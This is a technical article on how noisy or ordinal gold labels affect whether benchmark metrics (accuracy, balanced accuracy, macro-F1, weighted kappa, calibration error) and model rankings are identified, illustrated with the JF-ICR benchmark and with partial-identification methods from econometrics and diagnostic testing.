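# Identifiability audits for evaluation metrics when gold labels are noisy or ordinal

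## Ordinal labels, label errors and the metrics in question

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, each with a stored answer called a gold label. To score a language model, an evaluator runs it on the items and compares its outputs with the gold labels. People assign these labels and sometimes make mistakes, so a model's score against the gold labels can differ from its score against correct ones. An identifiability audit checks how much this matters for each metric, meaning each rule that turns the comparison into a single number. The auditor asks whether the available data determine a model's score against the correct labels, whether they determine the ranking of the models, and which claims of the form "model A beats model B" someone may then publish.

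The audit gets harder when the labels are ordinal, meaning that the categories have an order but no agreed distance between neighbours. *An Effectiveness Metric for Ordinal Classification* (Amigó, Mizzaro and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of peer review, where verdicts run from strong accept to strong reject and nobody knows whether each step marks the same change in a reviewer's opinion. Treating the categories as evenly spaced numbers can mislead. *A Dual-Perspective NLG Meta-Evaluation Framework with Automatic Benchmark and Better Interpretability* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) took machine-written summaries that three people had each rated from 1 to 5 and had humans compare pairs of them afresh. The new judgements matched the order of the average ratings in 88% of pairs when the averages were neighbouring whole numbers, such as 1 and 2, but in only 42% when one average was a fraction,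 such as 1 and 4/3. Some drop was to be expected because the fractional pairs were also closer together, but the averages clearly contained less information than their decimals suggested.

### How a gold label is made, and how it goes wrong

The running example is JF-ICR (Japanese Financial Implicit Commitment Recognition), a set of investors' questions and companies' answers. A model reads one exchange and places the answer on a five-step scale: −2 for a strong refusal, −1 for a weak refusal, 0 for a neutral or hedged answer, +1 for a weak or qualified commitment and +2 for a strong commitment. In *EBISU*, Peng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) took the exchanges from the published transcripts of four companies and kept only single questions on a single topic. They wrote a labelling guideline with Japanese finance experts and revised it over several trial rounds. A doctoral student with a background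 in financial mathematics and a researcher with nearly two decades in the Japanese market then independently labelled every item. A senior expert settled their disagreements (adjudication).

Peng and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.877 between the two annotators. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance; it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount that chance alone would give. The figure belongs to a version of the dataset with 94 items. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for JF-ICR*, the description on the site that hosts the data, still gives 94, but Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP*, who audited the benchmark, downloaded a test split of 253 items in April 2026. They had no record of the annotators' separate labels. The 253 items divide very unevenly:

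| Label | Meaning | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Strong refusal | 2 | 0.8% |
| −1 | Weak refusal | 11 | 4.3% |
| 0 | Neutral or hedged | 72 | 28.5% |
| +1 | Weak commitment | 139 | 54.9% |
| +2 | Strong commitment | 29 | 11.5% |

If the 94 items had the same mix of classes, a kappa of 0.877 would mean that the annotators disagreed on about 7 items in 100. That is good agreement for a task like this, but it doesn't give the error rate of the final labels. Adjudication corrects some of the disagreements, but it misses errors where both annotators misread an answer in the same way.

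The recorded label is the one stored in the benchmark and used for scoring. The true label, which nobody observes directly, is the one an item would have if someone applied the rubric (the written rules for the categories) without error.

Some labels are wrong because an annotator lost concentration or hit the wrong key, and these errors can land anywhere on the scale. Others are wrong because the item is hard to judge. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) makes this distinction and suggests that random errors are probably easier to fix. On an ordinal scale, a hard item usually sits near a boundary, so the likely error is a step to the neighbouring category. Chang and colleagues give a paraphrased case from JF-ICR in which an investor asks whether the company would consider a higher dividend, and the company replies that it will consider the point positively. The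 recorded label is +1, but a reader who hears a polite evasion would choose 0.

The rubric may also fail to determine the label. In their guideline for JF-ICR, Peng and colleagues list the Japanese for "we have no thought of changing the policy" as a sign of +2 when it directly answers a question about policy. One of their model cases for −1 is "at present we have no thought of changing the dividend policy". The two wordings differ mainly by "at present", but their labels are three steps apart. An annotator could defend either label for many real answers, and more careful annotation would not settle which is right. The choice of rubric can matter even more. An answer that declines to comment gets 0 in Peng and colleagues' guideline, since it neither accepts nor rejects a future action, but in one of the rubrics that Chang and colleagues wrote for their tests it counts as an explicit refusal,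 −2. So a true label exists only relative to a rubric, and only where the rubric is clear enough to determine one.

### One table, six metrics

Six metrics matter for JF-ICR and similar tasks, and an evaluator can compute all of them from the confusion matrix. Its entry $n_{ij}$ is the number of items for which the model predicted class $i$ and the recorded label was $j$. The row total $r_i$ is how often the model predicted $i$, the column total $c_j$ is how many items carry the label $j$, $N$ is the number of items and $K$ is the number of classes (five here). *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) treats a metric as a function from this table to one number. Reducing the table to one number loses information, and the metrics differ in which information they lose.

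**Exact accuracy** is the share of items on the diagonal of the table:

$$\text{Acc}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i n_{ii}$$

Exact accuracy gives credit only for exact matches, so it penalizes a miss by one step as much as a miss by four. *Generating health variables for a synthetic population of Santa Catarina, Brazil* (2026) illustrates this with self-rated health. For a person in "very poor" health, the prediction "very good" is penalized as much as the prediction "poor". Peng and colleagues chose exact accuracy as the official metric of JF-ICR and list this equal treatment of errors among the benchmark's limitations.

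**Within-one accuracy** extends the credit to the neighbouring categories:

$$\text{Acc}_{\pm1}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{|i-j|\le 1} n_{ij}$$

This metric takes the order of the classes into account, but it gives a prediction one class off the same full credit as an exact match, so a model that is always one class off scores 1.

**Balanced accuracy** starts from the recall of each class, $R_k=n_{kk}/c_k$, the share of that class's items that the model gets right. It is the plain average of the recalls:

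$$\text{BA}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_k R_k$$

Opitz interprets balanced accuracy as the chance that the model correctly labels an item drawn at random from a randomly chosen class. Rare classes therefore count as much as common ones. On JF-ICR, one strong refusal has about seventy times the weight of one weak commitment (139 divided by 2).

**Worst-class accuracy** keeps only the lowest recall:

$$\text{WCA}=\min_k R_k$$

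It rewards a model for having no class that it fails badly, and changes in any other class leave it where it was.

**Macro-F1** brings in precision as well, $P_k=n_{kk}/r_k$, the share of the model's predictions of class $k$ that match the recorded label. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages it over the classes:

$$\text{Macro-F1}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{2n_{kk}}{r_k+c_k}$$

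A model does well on macro-F1 by finding the items of every class without predicting any class too often. Some researchers use the same name for a different quantity, the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, and the two can differ by as much as 0.5. Opitz read 42 overview papers from SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing competitions, and found a formula for the metric in only 23.8% of them.

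**Weighted kappa**, which goes back to Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, charges each error according to its distance and then compares the total with what chance would produce. With a charge $v_{ij}$ for predicting $i$ when the label is $j$,

$$\kappa_w = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j} v_{ij}\,n_{ij}/N}{\sum_{i,j} v_{ij}\,r_i c_j/N^2}$$

The numerator is the observed disagreement. The denominator is the disagreement expected if the model's predictions kept their overall frequencies but were unrelated to the labels. Linear weights set $v_{ij}=|i-j|/(K-1)$ and quadratic weights set $v_{ij}=(i-j)^2/(K-1)^2$. Software manuals such as MedCalc's *Inter-Rater Agreement (Kappa)* express these as agreement weights, $1-v_{ij}$. On a five-point scale, the agreement weights for predictions that are zero to four steps from the label are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 under linear weighting, and 1, 0.94, 0.75, 0.44 and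 0 under quadratic weighting.

The choice between linear and quadratic weights can change a weighted kappa substantially, so a kappa reported without its weights is hard to interpret. Linear weights penalize a four-step disagreement four times as heavily as a one-step disagreement, and quadratic weights penalize it sixteen times as heavily. In *Rating scales to inform balance exercise difficulty during rehabilitation*, patients and physiotherapists rated the difficulty of balance exercises on a five-point scale, and the same ratings gave a weighted kappa of 0.58 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights.

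Neither set of weights comes from the data. Amigó and colleagues object to weighted kappa for this reason, since it needs distances between categories and an ordinal scale doesn't define any. But the metrics without such distances can give a prediction the same score even when it moves closer to the right category. Amigó and colleagues instead derive closeness from the data, treating two categories as close when few items fall between them. The drawback is that the distances change whenever the mix of items changes.

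Which model is best can depend on the metric, even when every label is correct. Opitz recomputed the results of a 2017 SemEval contest on tweet sentiment, which the organisers had decided by balanced accuracy. Among the eight best systems, the one in fifth place had the highest exact accuracy, at 66.4%, compared with 65.1% and 65.8% for the joint winners.

### A worked example: always predict +1

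A rule that always answers +1 has a confusion matrix on JF-ICR with only one nonzero row, which contains the class counts 2, 11, 72, 139 and 29.

The rule is right on the 139 weak commitments, so exact accuracy is 139/253 = 0.549. It is within one step on the classes 0, +1 and +2, so within-one accuracy is (72 + 139 + 29)/253 = 240/253 = 0.949. (Chang and colleagues report about 0.91 for this baseline, which does not fit their class counts.) Recall is 1 for the class +1 and 0 for the other four, so balanced accuracy is 0.2 and worst-class accuracy is 0. F1 is 2 × 139/(253 + 139) = 0.709 for the class +1 and 0 for the others, so macro-F1 is 0.709/5 = 0.142.

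Weighted kappa is 0 for the model with either linear or quadratic weights. Since the model always predicts +1, that row's total is $N$, and $r_i c_j/N^2$ equals $n_{ij}/N$ in every cell of the table. Observed and expected disagreement are therefore equal, at 0.127 with linear weights and 0.040 with quadratic weights.

Now change the rule slightly and let it also recognise the two strong refusals, with every other answer still +1.

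| Metric | Always +1 | Always +1, but both strong refusals right |
|---|---|---|
| Exact accuracy | 0.549 | 0.557 |
| Within-one accuracy | 0.949 | 0.957 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.142 | 0.343 |
| Worst-class accuracy | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0 | 0.078 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0 | 0.184 |

Two of the 253 items are enough to double balanced accuracy and more than double macro-F1, while exact accuracy barely changes. If an annotator had mislabelled those two items, most of the apparent gain on the class-averaged metrics would come from those errors. Worst-class accuracy stays at 0 because the rule still misses every item in three other classes.

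### The transition matrix and independent label errors

All the scores above use recorded labels. To relate them to scores against true labels, an auditor needs to describe how true labels turn into recorded ones, usually with a transition matrix $T$. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) defines the entry $T_{kj}$ as the probability that an item with true label $j$ receives the recorded label $k$. If labelling is perfect, every diagonal entry is 1 and the rest are 0. If annotators err only by one step, the non-zero entries all lie on the diagonal or immediately beside it.

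The matrix becomes useful with an assumption, which is that label errors are independent: given the true label, errors in the recorded label are unrelated to the model's predictions. Write $q_{ij}$ for the probability that the model predicts $i$ on an item whose true label is $j$, and $\tilde q_{ik}$ for the probability that it predicts $i$ on an item whose recorded label is $k$ (both are joint probabilities, so each table sums to 1). Then

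$$\tilde q_{ik}=\sum_j q_{ij}\,T_{kj}$$

$T$ turns the true confusion matrix into the recorded one by moving some of each column's counts into neighbouring columns. Suppose the true counts on JF-ICR were the ones in the table of classes, and annotators recorded one true +1 in ten as 0 but made no other errors. A model that predicted every true label correctly would then be marked wrong on about 14 items, and its exact accuracy would be about 0.945.

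De Juan and colleagues start from an assumption that sounds stronger, that the recorded label depends on nothing about the item except its true label. This implies independent label errors, because a model's prediction depends only on the item's text and perhaps some randomness of its own. They call the assumption standard and report that it has worked in practice even where the error rate varies from item to item. But that experience comes from training classifiers on noisy labels, and scoring is more sensitive to violations of the assumption.

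With ordinal labels, models and annotators may make the same errors. The answer about considering a dividend "positively" is hard for a human annotator to label, and probably hard for a language model for the same reason. If both take a polite evasion for a weak commitment, the model gets credit for repeating the annotator's error, while a model that read the answer correctly loses a point. Two models with the same true accuracy could then get different recorded scores, with the higher score going to the one whose mistakes more closely match the annotators'.

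Even if we assume independence, $T$ is unknown. Each of its five columns must sum to 1, which leaves twenty free parameters. JF-ICR stores only one final label per item and has no data on how often annotators confuse one category with another.

People tend to confuse three problems with a benchmark score, partly because Chang and colleagues call a metric "identifiable" when it passes tests of its headroom, class sizes and noise, none of which concerns wrong labels. Sampling error arises because the 253 items are one sample of many possible ones, so another sample would give somewhat different scores and a larger one would give steadier scores. Lack of resolution means a metric cannot separate the models on this dataset even with perfect labels, either because a trivial rule already scores close to the maximum or because the result depends on a handful of items. Lack of identification means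 two situations with different true scores would produce exactly the same recorded data, so no amount of further data of the same kind could distinguish them.

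## What it means for a score to be unidentified

A score is identified if the distribution of the observed data and the stated assumptions together determine its value, and unidentified otherwise. On a benchmark with one label per item, the observed data are the model's predictions and the recorded labels.

Suppose that 800 investor exchanges carry the label 0 or +1, 400 of each, and that a model agrees with the label on 640 of them. Its recorded accuracy is 0.80. Three different sets of true labels could lie behind this result:

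| Situation | Predicted 0, truly 0 | Predicted 0, truly +1 | Predicted +1, truly 0 | Predicted +1, truly +1 | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 320 | 80 | 80 | 320 | 0.80 |
| Random slips | 350 | 50 | 50 | 350 | 0.875 |
| Shared mistakes | 280 | 120 | 120 | 280 | 0.70 |

Three situations can produce the same table of predictions against recorded labels, with 320, 80, 80 and 320 items. In the first, the labels are clean because the annotators made no errors. In the second, the annotators made random slips, giving one item in ten the wrong label regardless of what the model predicted. Of the 350 items that are truly 0 and predicted 0, 35 are then labelled +1. Of the 50 that are truly +1 and predicted 0, 5 are labelled 0, so 320 items are both predicted and labelled 0. In the third, the annotators also mislabelled 80 items, but the model made the same mistake on every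 one.

More items of the same kind wouldn't make the score identifiable. With 80,000 exchanges, an auditor would know the recorded proportions (0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4) very precisely, but clean labels, random slips and shared mistakes could all produce those proportions. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) separates identification from estimation for this reason. Identification is about whether different underlying values could generate the same distribution of data. Estimation, which a larger sample does improve, is about how closely a finite sample recovers a value that the distribution determines.

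If labelling errors are unrestricted, the labels can't narrow down the true share of positive items. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove this in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* for yes-or-no labels assigned by language models. Every share from 0 to 1 fits the data, because the labels might be unrelated to the truth and would then look the same whatever the true share was. Requiring that true positives be labelled positive at least as often as true negatives doesn't help, because the two rates could still be equal. An interval that covers the true share 95% of the time in all these cases must therefore be the whole range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time, at any sample size. An auditor can rule out labels this bad only by assumption, even for a serious benchmark, where nobody expects them.

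### When the transition matrix is known

An auditor who knows how the annotators err can do much better. If label errors are independent, the same transition matrix $T$ applies whatever the model predicted, so it turns the true confusion matrix $Q$ into the recorded one, $\tilde Q$, and the auditor can reverse the step. In matrix form (with both tables as proportions),

$$\tilde Q = Q\,T^{\top}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Q=\tilde Q\,(T^{\top})^{-1}$$

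as long as $T$ has an inverse. In the example with random slips, $T$ has 0.9 on the diagonal and 0.1 off it, and its inverse has 1.125 and −0.125. The auditor computes 320 × 1.125 − 80 × 0.125 = 350 and recovers the true table cell by cell. All six metrics are functions of this table, so a known, invertible $T$ identifies every one of them. Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, derive the matching equation for a single item from the same kind of assumption: the probabilities of its recorded labels are $T$ times the probabilities of its true labels.

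If annotators cannot tell two categories apart at all, such as weak refusals and neutral answers, both receive the same mix of labels. Two columns of $T$ are then identical, so $T$ has no inverse. Inverting $T$ causes problems even when annotators can partly tell the categories apart. If they flipped 40% of the labels in a two-class task, the inverse would have entries of 3 and −2 instead of 1.125 and −0.125, and it would magnify any sampling error in the recorded table along with the signal.

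Usually nobody knows $T$. In the 800-item example, suppose the auditor assumes independence and equal error rates for both labels, but doesn't know the rate. Any rate from 0 to 20% fits the recorded table, with true accuracy rising from 0.80 to 1 as the rate increases. Rates between 20% and 50% are impossible because they would require negative counts. Rates of 80% or more also fit, with true accuracies of 0.20 or less, because the annotators would then have nearly reversed the two labels. An auditor can reasonably dismiss that case, but only by making another assumption.

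Zhang and colleagues show why this problem is general and not limited to small tables. If a few texts typical of one class are mixed into those typical of another, and the error rates are changed to compensate, the distribution of texts and recorded labels stays exactly the same. (Their printed algebra balances for only one of the two recorded labels, but the argument holds if annotators sometimes make the error in both directions.) They avoid the problem by assuming a particular mathematical form for how class probabilities depend on the text. A benchmark that stores 253 answers and one label for each offers little basis for choosing such a form.

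When the transition matrix is unknown and each item has a single label, all six metrics are unidentified in general. There are trivial exceptions, such as the rule that always predicts +1, whose scores are identified because its predictions don't depend on the item. Its weighted kappa is 0 whenever the true labels include more than one class, and its balanced accuracy is 0.2 whenever they include every class.

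### The same failure for calibration error

Hanada and Futami prove the corresponding result for expected calibration error, a metric that isn't computed from the confusion matrix. It applies to models that output a probability rather than a class. Such a model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the items to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are in fact positive. Expected calibration error is the average absolute gap between the model's probability and the true frequency of positives at that probability. They use two cases to show whether one annotator's labels can determine this error.

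In both, the model's probability $z$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the annotator's errors depend only on the true label. The first annotator calls 20% of true negatives and 80% of true positives positive, and the true frequency of positives is $0.25+0.5z$. The second annotator is more careful, with 10% and 90%, and the true frequency is $0.3125+0.375z$. Multiplying out gives the same frequency of positive labels each time:

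$$0.2+0.6\,(0.25+0.5z)\;=\;0.1+0.8\,(0.3125+0.375z)\;=\;0.35+0.3z$$

At $z=0.9$, for instance, either annotator would mark 62% of the items positive, but the true frequency is 70% with the first annotator and 65% with the second. The calibration error is 1/8 with the first and 5/32 with the second, which is a quarter larger, and collecting more items would not show the auditor which annotator produced the labels.

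These two cases belong to a continuous family. The labels are consistent with any false-positive rate below 0.35 combined with any true-positive rate above 0.65. The more worrying cases are near those limits, where the true frequency of positives approaches $z$ itself, so the same labels could come from an almost perfectly calibrated model and a poor annotator. Someone who took the labels at face value would report an error of 0.175 for that model.

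The score is unidentified even though the proof assumes independence, the assumption auditors tend to worry about most. If the annotator's two error rates are known, Hanada and Futami's correction removes the distortion by subtracting the false-positive rate from each label (1 for positive, 0 for negative) and dividing by the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. The rates must come from a source other than that annotator's labels, such as the additional raters or trusted labels discussed later.

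### Bounds on accuracy without independence

A score that the data cannot fix may still lie in a known range. Suppose the auditor is willing to say only that at most a share $e$ of the recorded labels is wrong. The model's mark on an item can change only if that item's label is wrong, so

$$|\,\text{Acc}_{\text{true}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{recorded}}\,|\le e$$

This holds for any transition matrix and any relation between the model's errors and the annotators'. The ends of the resulting range are identification bounds, limits that would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind.

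Chang and colleagues tested four language models on JF-ICR, and the best of them, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a recorded exact accuracy of 0.617. With $e=0.05$, its true accuracy lies between 0.567 and 0.667. The low end applies if the model repeated the annotators' error on every mislabelled item, and the high end if it gave the true answer on every one. Both are possible, so narrowing the bounds requires further assumptions.

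Independence would shrink this range to a point. Suppose exactly 5% of the labels in each class are wrong, independently of the model, and the errors fall evenly on the other four classes. A correct prediction then earns its point with probability 0.95. A wrong one earns a point by luck, when the label error lands on the model's answer, with probability 0.05/4 = 0.0125. If $a$ is the true accuracy,

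$$0.617=0.95\,a+0.0125\,(1-a)\quad\Rightarrow\quad a=0.645$$

If 5% of the labels in each class are wrong and the errors are independent, the same calculation gives an answer between 0.630 and 0.649, whether or not the errors are evenly spread. The correction depends mainly on independence, which also determines its direction. Random errors lower a score like this one more than they raise it, so the correction is upwards. A model that shares the annotators' misreadings would need a correction downwards.

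Sampling error adds to this uncertainty. Chang and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.557 to 0.676 for the 0.617. Widening it by $e$ on each side gives 0.507 to 0.726. With 100 times as many items, sampling error would shrink to about 0.006 on each side, but the widened interval would still run from about 0.561 to 0.673.

Errors on an ordinal scale are often small, and an auditor can use this. Suppose that no recorded label is more than one step from the true one, and consider within-one accuracy. If a prediction matches the recorded label, it is at most one step from the true label and still counts. If it is one step off the recorded label, it may be two steps off the true one and become a miss. If it is two steps off, it may turn out to be one step off and become a hit. Predictions three or four steps off stay misses. Writing $d_1$ and $d_2$ for the shares of predictions one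 and two steps from the recorded label,

$$\text{Acc}_{\pm1}-\min(e,d_1)\;\le\;\text{Acc}_{\pm1}^{\text{true}}\;\le\;\text{Acc}_{\pm1}+\min(e,d_2)$$

The rule that always predicts +1 has a recorded within-one accuracy of 0.949. It is one step off on 101 items (a share of 0.399) and two steps off on 11 ($d_2 = 0.043$). With $e=0.05$, its true score lies between 0.899 and 0.992, because it can be at most $d_2$ above the recorded score and at most $e$ below it. Most reasonably accurate models will have a similarly lopsided range, because they make many more one-step errors than two-step errors. Tolerating small errors therefore does little to protect within-one accuracy from label noise, since exact matches keep their credit after a one-step labelling error but predictions that were already one step off can lose it.

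### One wrong label in a class of two

A bound on the overall share of wrong labels does little to limit the share within a rare class. In JF-ICR, a bound of five per cent allows 12 wrong labels, and all 12 could be among the 13 recorded refusals.

A model that predicts −2 for both recorded strong refusals and for nothing else has an F1 of 2 × 2/(2 + 2) = 1 on that class. If one of the two answers is truly a weak refusal, only one of the model's two predictions of −2 is right and the class has one true member, so F1 falls to 2 × 1/(2 + 1) = 0.667. This lowers macro-F1, which averages over five classes, by 0.067. The weak-refusal class also gains an item that the model missed, which lowers macro-F1 by at most another 0.009. Exact accuracy falls by 1/253, or 0.004. If the second strong refusal is also mislabeled, F1 on the class drops to 0, and the two label errors together lower macro-F1 by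 0.2 through this class.

Balanced accuracy behaves differently. In the same example with one wrong label, recall on strong refusals stays at 1 because the model still finds the only true one. A wrong label does change recall when the model finds only one of the two items labeled as strong refusals, which gives a measured recall of 0.5. The true recall is 1 if the missed item is mislabeled and 0 if the found item is. One label can therefore move balanced accuracy by about 0.1 in either direction and worst-class accuracy by as much as 0.5. If both labels are wrong and no other item is truly a strong refusal, the class is empty, so recall on it is undefined, and so are both metrics over five classes.

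For weighted kappa there is no equally simple formula, because wrong labels change both the observed disagreement and the disagreement expected by chance. The auditor has to search. Let $x_{ikj}$ be the number of items with prediction $i$, recorded label $k$ and true label $j$. The search looks for the values of $x$ that make kappa as small or as large as possible, under these conditions:

- for each pair of prediction and recorded label, the $x_{ikj}$ add up to the recorded count;
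- the items with $j\neq k$ number at most $eN$;
- if the auditor assumes one-step errors, $x_{ikj}=0$ wherever $j$ and $k$ are more than one step apart.

The auditor sees the model's predictions, so the row totals $r_i$ are the same for every choice of true labels. Observed and expected disagreement are then both linear in $x$, and standard linear programming software can find the smallest and largest ratio of the two. Macro-F1 is harder to bound because it adds up five ratios with different denominators. The auditor can fix the true class totals, find the lowest and highest macro-F1, and repeat for every possible set of totals.

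For example, the rule that answers +1 everywhere except on the two strong refusals, which it gets right, has a quadratic kappa of 0.184. If up to two labels may be wrong in any way, the true value lies between −0.093 and 0.193. The lower bound occurs if both strong refusals are really strong commitments, which no competent annotator would confuse. If errors are at most one step, the range is 0.124 to 0.191. The bounds depend heavily on what kinds of error the auditor allows, and readers of the benchmark can check the one-step assumption against the rubric and debate it.

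### Survey data and medical tests

This reasoning comes from econometrics, where it is called partial identification. The analyst states what the data and a weak assumption jointly imply, and accepts a range if they don't imply a single value. Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski worked out in 1995 what an upper limit on the share of erroneous data implies about a distribution. Molinari (2008), in *Partial identification of probability distributions with misclassified data*, studied categories that respondents or record-keepers get wrong. As *Identification of finite mixtures* (2014) presents it, she starts from a matrix equation of the same form as the one for the confusion matrix, in which the recorded distribution equals a matrix of misclassification probabilities times the true distribution. The analyst writes down every restriction on the matrix that seems credible and finds all the true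 distributions that remain possible. Molinari showed that this yields a range for any numerical summary of the distribution, and the search for kappa applies the same idea. Her example was the type of pension plan that older Americans reported in a survey.

In an appendix to *Skip sequencing* (2008), an article on questionnaire design, Manski and Molinari give two versions of the limit on errors. The first caps the overall share of errors, which amounts to setting a minimum probability that the recorded and true values match. The second, stronger version sets a minimum probability of correct recording within every category. The difference matters for JF-ICR because only the second version prevents the errors from being concentrated in the two refusal classes.

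The closest parallel to a benchmark is in medicine, where researchers evaluate a new diagnostic test against an imperfect reference test, which corresponds to the gold label. Sensitivity is the share of sick people the test finds, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears, so they are recall on the positive and negative classes. Values measured against the reference are called "apparent", and apparent sensitivity can be far from the true value when the condition is rare. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* gives the example of a classifier that gets 80% of positives and 80% of negatives right, judged by a reference that gets 90% of each right. If 10% of items are positive and the errors are independent, half of the items the reference marks as positive are really negative, and apparent sensitivity drops from 0.8 to 0.5.

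Shared errors have the opposite effect. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* describes a hypothetical test with a true sensitivity of 80%, compared with a reference that finds only half of the cases but produces no false positives. The test's apparent sensitivity equals the true 80% if errors are independent, but rises to 96% if the two tests have a correlation of 0.4 among the sick.

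Medical statisticians have had methods to correct for an imperfect reference for decades. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, compare two that require the reference's sensitivity and specificity. When these are known, the standard correction gives a single answer if the errors are also independent. Obradović (2023), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, still assumes knowledge of the reference's accuracy but does not assume that the errors are independent.

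His bounds take two steps. Let $s_1$ and $s_0$ be the sensitivity and specificity of the reference. The share of people who are sick follows from the share whom the reference calls positive:

$$P(\text{sick})=\frac{P(\text{reference positive})+s_0-1}{s_1+s_0-1}$$

This also gives the number of people on whom the reference is wrong in each direction. We still don't know how often the new test is wrong on the same people, so the bounds come from the smallest and largest overlap that the counts permit. In Obradović's example, $s_1=s_0=0.9$, half of the people test positive on the reference, and the new test agrees with it on 90% of the positives and 90% of the negatives. Of every 100 people, 50 are then sick. Among the 45 who are positive on both tests, between 0 and 5 may be healthy. Among the 5 who are positive only on the new test, between 0 and 5 may be sick. The new test therefore detects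 between 40 and 50 of the 50 sick people, and its sensitivity lies between 0.8 and 1. Specificity has the same range, and the two rise and fall together.

In this example, the convenient assumption of independence would imply that the new test is perfect, which is the top of the range. Under the plausible assumption that the new test tends to repeat the reference's mistakes, for both the sick and the healthy, the top of the range falls to 0.9 with the same data. Language-model benchmarks look more like the second case, since the model and the annotators read the same text.

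Obradović then applied the method to BinaxNOW, a widely used rapid test for COVID-19. The interim and final results of the study behind its US emergency authorisation gave apparent false-negative rates of 8.3% and 15.4%. The reference was a laboratory PCR test, which misses some infections. If PCR detects 90% of infections and gives no false positives, the rapid test's true false-negative rate in that study was between 20% and 23.9%. This range is above both published figures because the study counted infected patients as healthy when PCR missed them, and the rapid test missed most of these patients too.

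### Are the bounds too wide to use?

Obradović argues that wide bounds can be narrowed only with a better reference or an assumption that may be false, even though someone who needs to choose a model may feel that "between 0.567 and 0.667" is no answer. The figure of 0.645 is more precise than that range only because of the independence assumption.

Bounds can also be narrow, and wide bounds can still be decisive. In a second study of the rapid test, the bounds on sensitivity were as little as 0.007 apart under plausible assumptions. In the authorisation study they were about four percentage points apart, but still cast doubt on whether the test had met the regulator's initial requirement of 80% sensitivity. For a benchmark, it is useful to report how large $e$ can become before a claim fails. Ignoring sampling error, the claim that Claude Sonnet 4.6 labels more than half of JF-ICR correctly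 holds until 11.7% of the labels are wrong. The claim that it labels at least 60% correctly fails at 1.7%, or five wrong labels.

A better objection is that nobody knows $e$. JF-ICR has no measured error rate for its final labels, so an auditor who picks 5% is guessing. Measuring the rate requires better labels, whose error rate someone would have to measure in turn. Obradović concedes this circularity but points out that the usual practice depends on a stronger assumption of the same kind. Reporting 0.617 as the model's accuracy, with no qualification, assumes that $e$ is 0. According to Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, algorithms that learn from noisy labels often require an outside limit on the errors too.

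The objection is strongest when the purpose is to rank models. The four models that Chang and colleagues tested differ by at most 0.075 in exact accuracy, so bounds of 0.05 on either side of each score overlap for every pair. But the order may still be identified, because the same labels score all four models. A wrong label that lowers one model's score often lowers another's too, and some kinds of error leave the order intact even though neither score is identified. Whether the order of two models is identified therefore needs a separate analysis.

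## Which metrics keep models in the right order

Label errors can leave two models' scores unidentified while the order of the models is identified. Suppose that annotators mislabel the same share $e$ of every class, that the wrong labels fall evenly on the other $K-1$ classes, and that the errors are independent of the models. The correction from 0.617 to 0.645 used one case of a general formula. For a model with true accuracy $a$,

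$$\text{Acc}_{\text{recorded}}=\frac{e}{K-1}+a\left(1-\frac{eK}{K-1}\right)$$

This is a straight line in $a$, and it rises as long as $e$ is below $(K-1)/K$, which is 80% with five classes. Every model lies on the same line, so the model with the higher true accuracy also has the higher recorded accuracy. The auditor doesn't need to know $e$, only that it is below the limit. The errors shrink the gaps between models a little. With five classes and $e=0.05$, the slope is 0.9375, so a recorded gap of 0.075 corresponds to a true gap of 0.080.

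In *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, Toner and Storkey (2024) derive this line and check it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They altered labels at a rate of 36%, trained a neural network, and plotted its recorded accuracy against its true accuracy after each pass through the training data. The points fell almost exactly on the predicted line.

They also prove that no other kind of label error preserves the accuracy ranking for every set of models and every dataset. They consider many items that the models cannot tell apart. If the true labels of these items are spread evenly over the classes, every prediction is equally good, so every prediction must match the recorded label equally often. If the items all belong to one class, every wrong prediction is equally bad, so every wrong prediction must have the same chance of matching the recorded label. Together these requirements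 force all the off-diagonal entries of the transition matrix to be equal. The error rate must also be the same on all items, since otherwise a model could score higher by being right mainly on items with reliable labels. Ordinal labels violate the requirement of equal off-diagonal entries almost by definition, because most labelling errors move an item to a neighbouring category.

### A reversal with independent errors

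In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 items, half are truly 0 and half are truly 1. Annotators record 30% of the true 0s as 1, independently of the models' predictions, and make no other errors. Model A has a recall of 0.90 on class 0 and 0.70 on class 1, while Model B has 0.60 and 0.95, respectively. Model A is better, with a true accuracy of 0.80 against 0.775.

A gets 680 points against the recorded labels: 315 from the 450 true 0s it labelled correctly, 15 from the 50 it got wrong, and 350 from the true 1s. B gets 210 + 60 + 475 = 745 from the same three groups. B gets the 60 points for wrong answers because both it and the annotators choose 1 too often.

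| Metric | A, true | B, true | A, recorded | B, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact accuracy | 0.800 | 0.775 | 0.680 | 0.745 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.800 | 0.775 | 0.731 | 0.712 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.798 | 0.768 | 0.679 | 0.715 |
| Worst-class accuracy | 0.700 | 0.600 | 0.562 | 0.600 |

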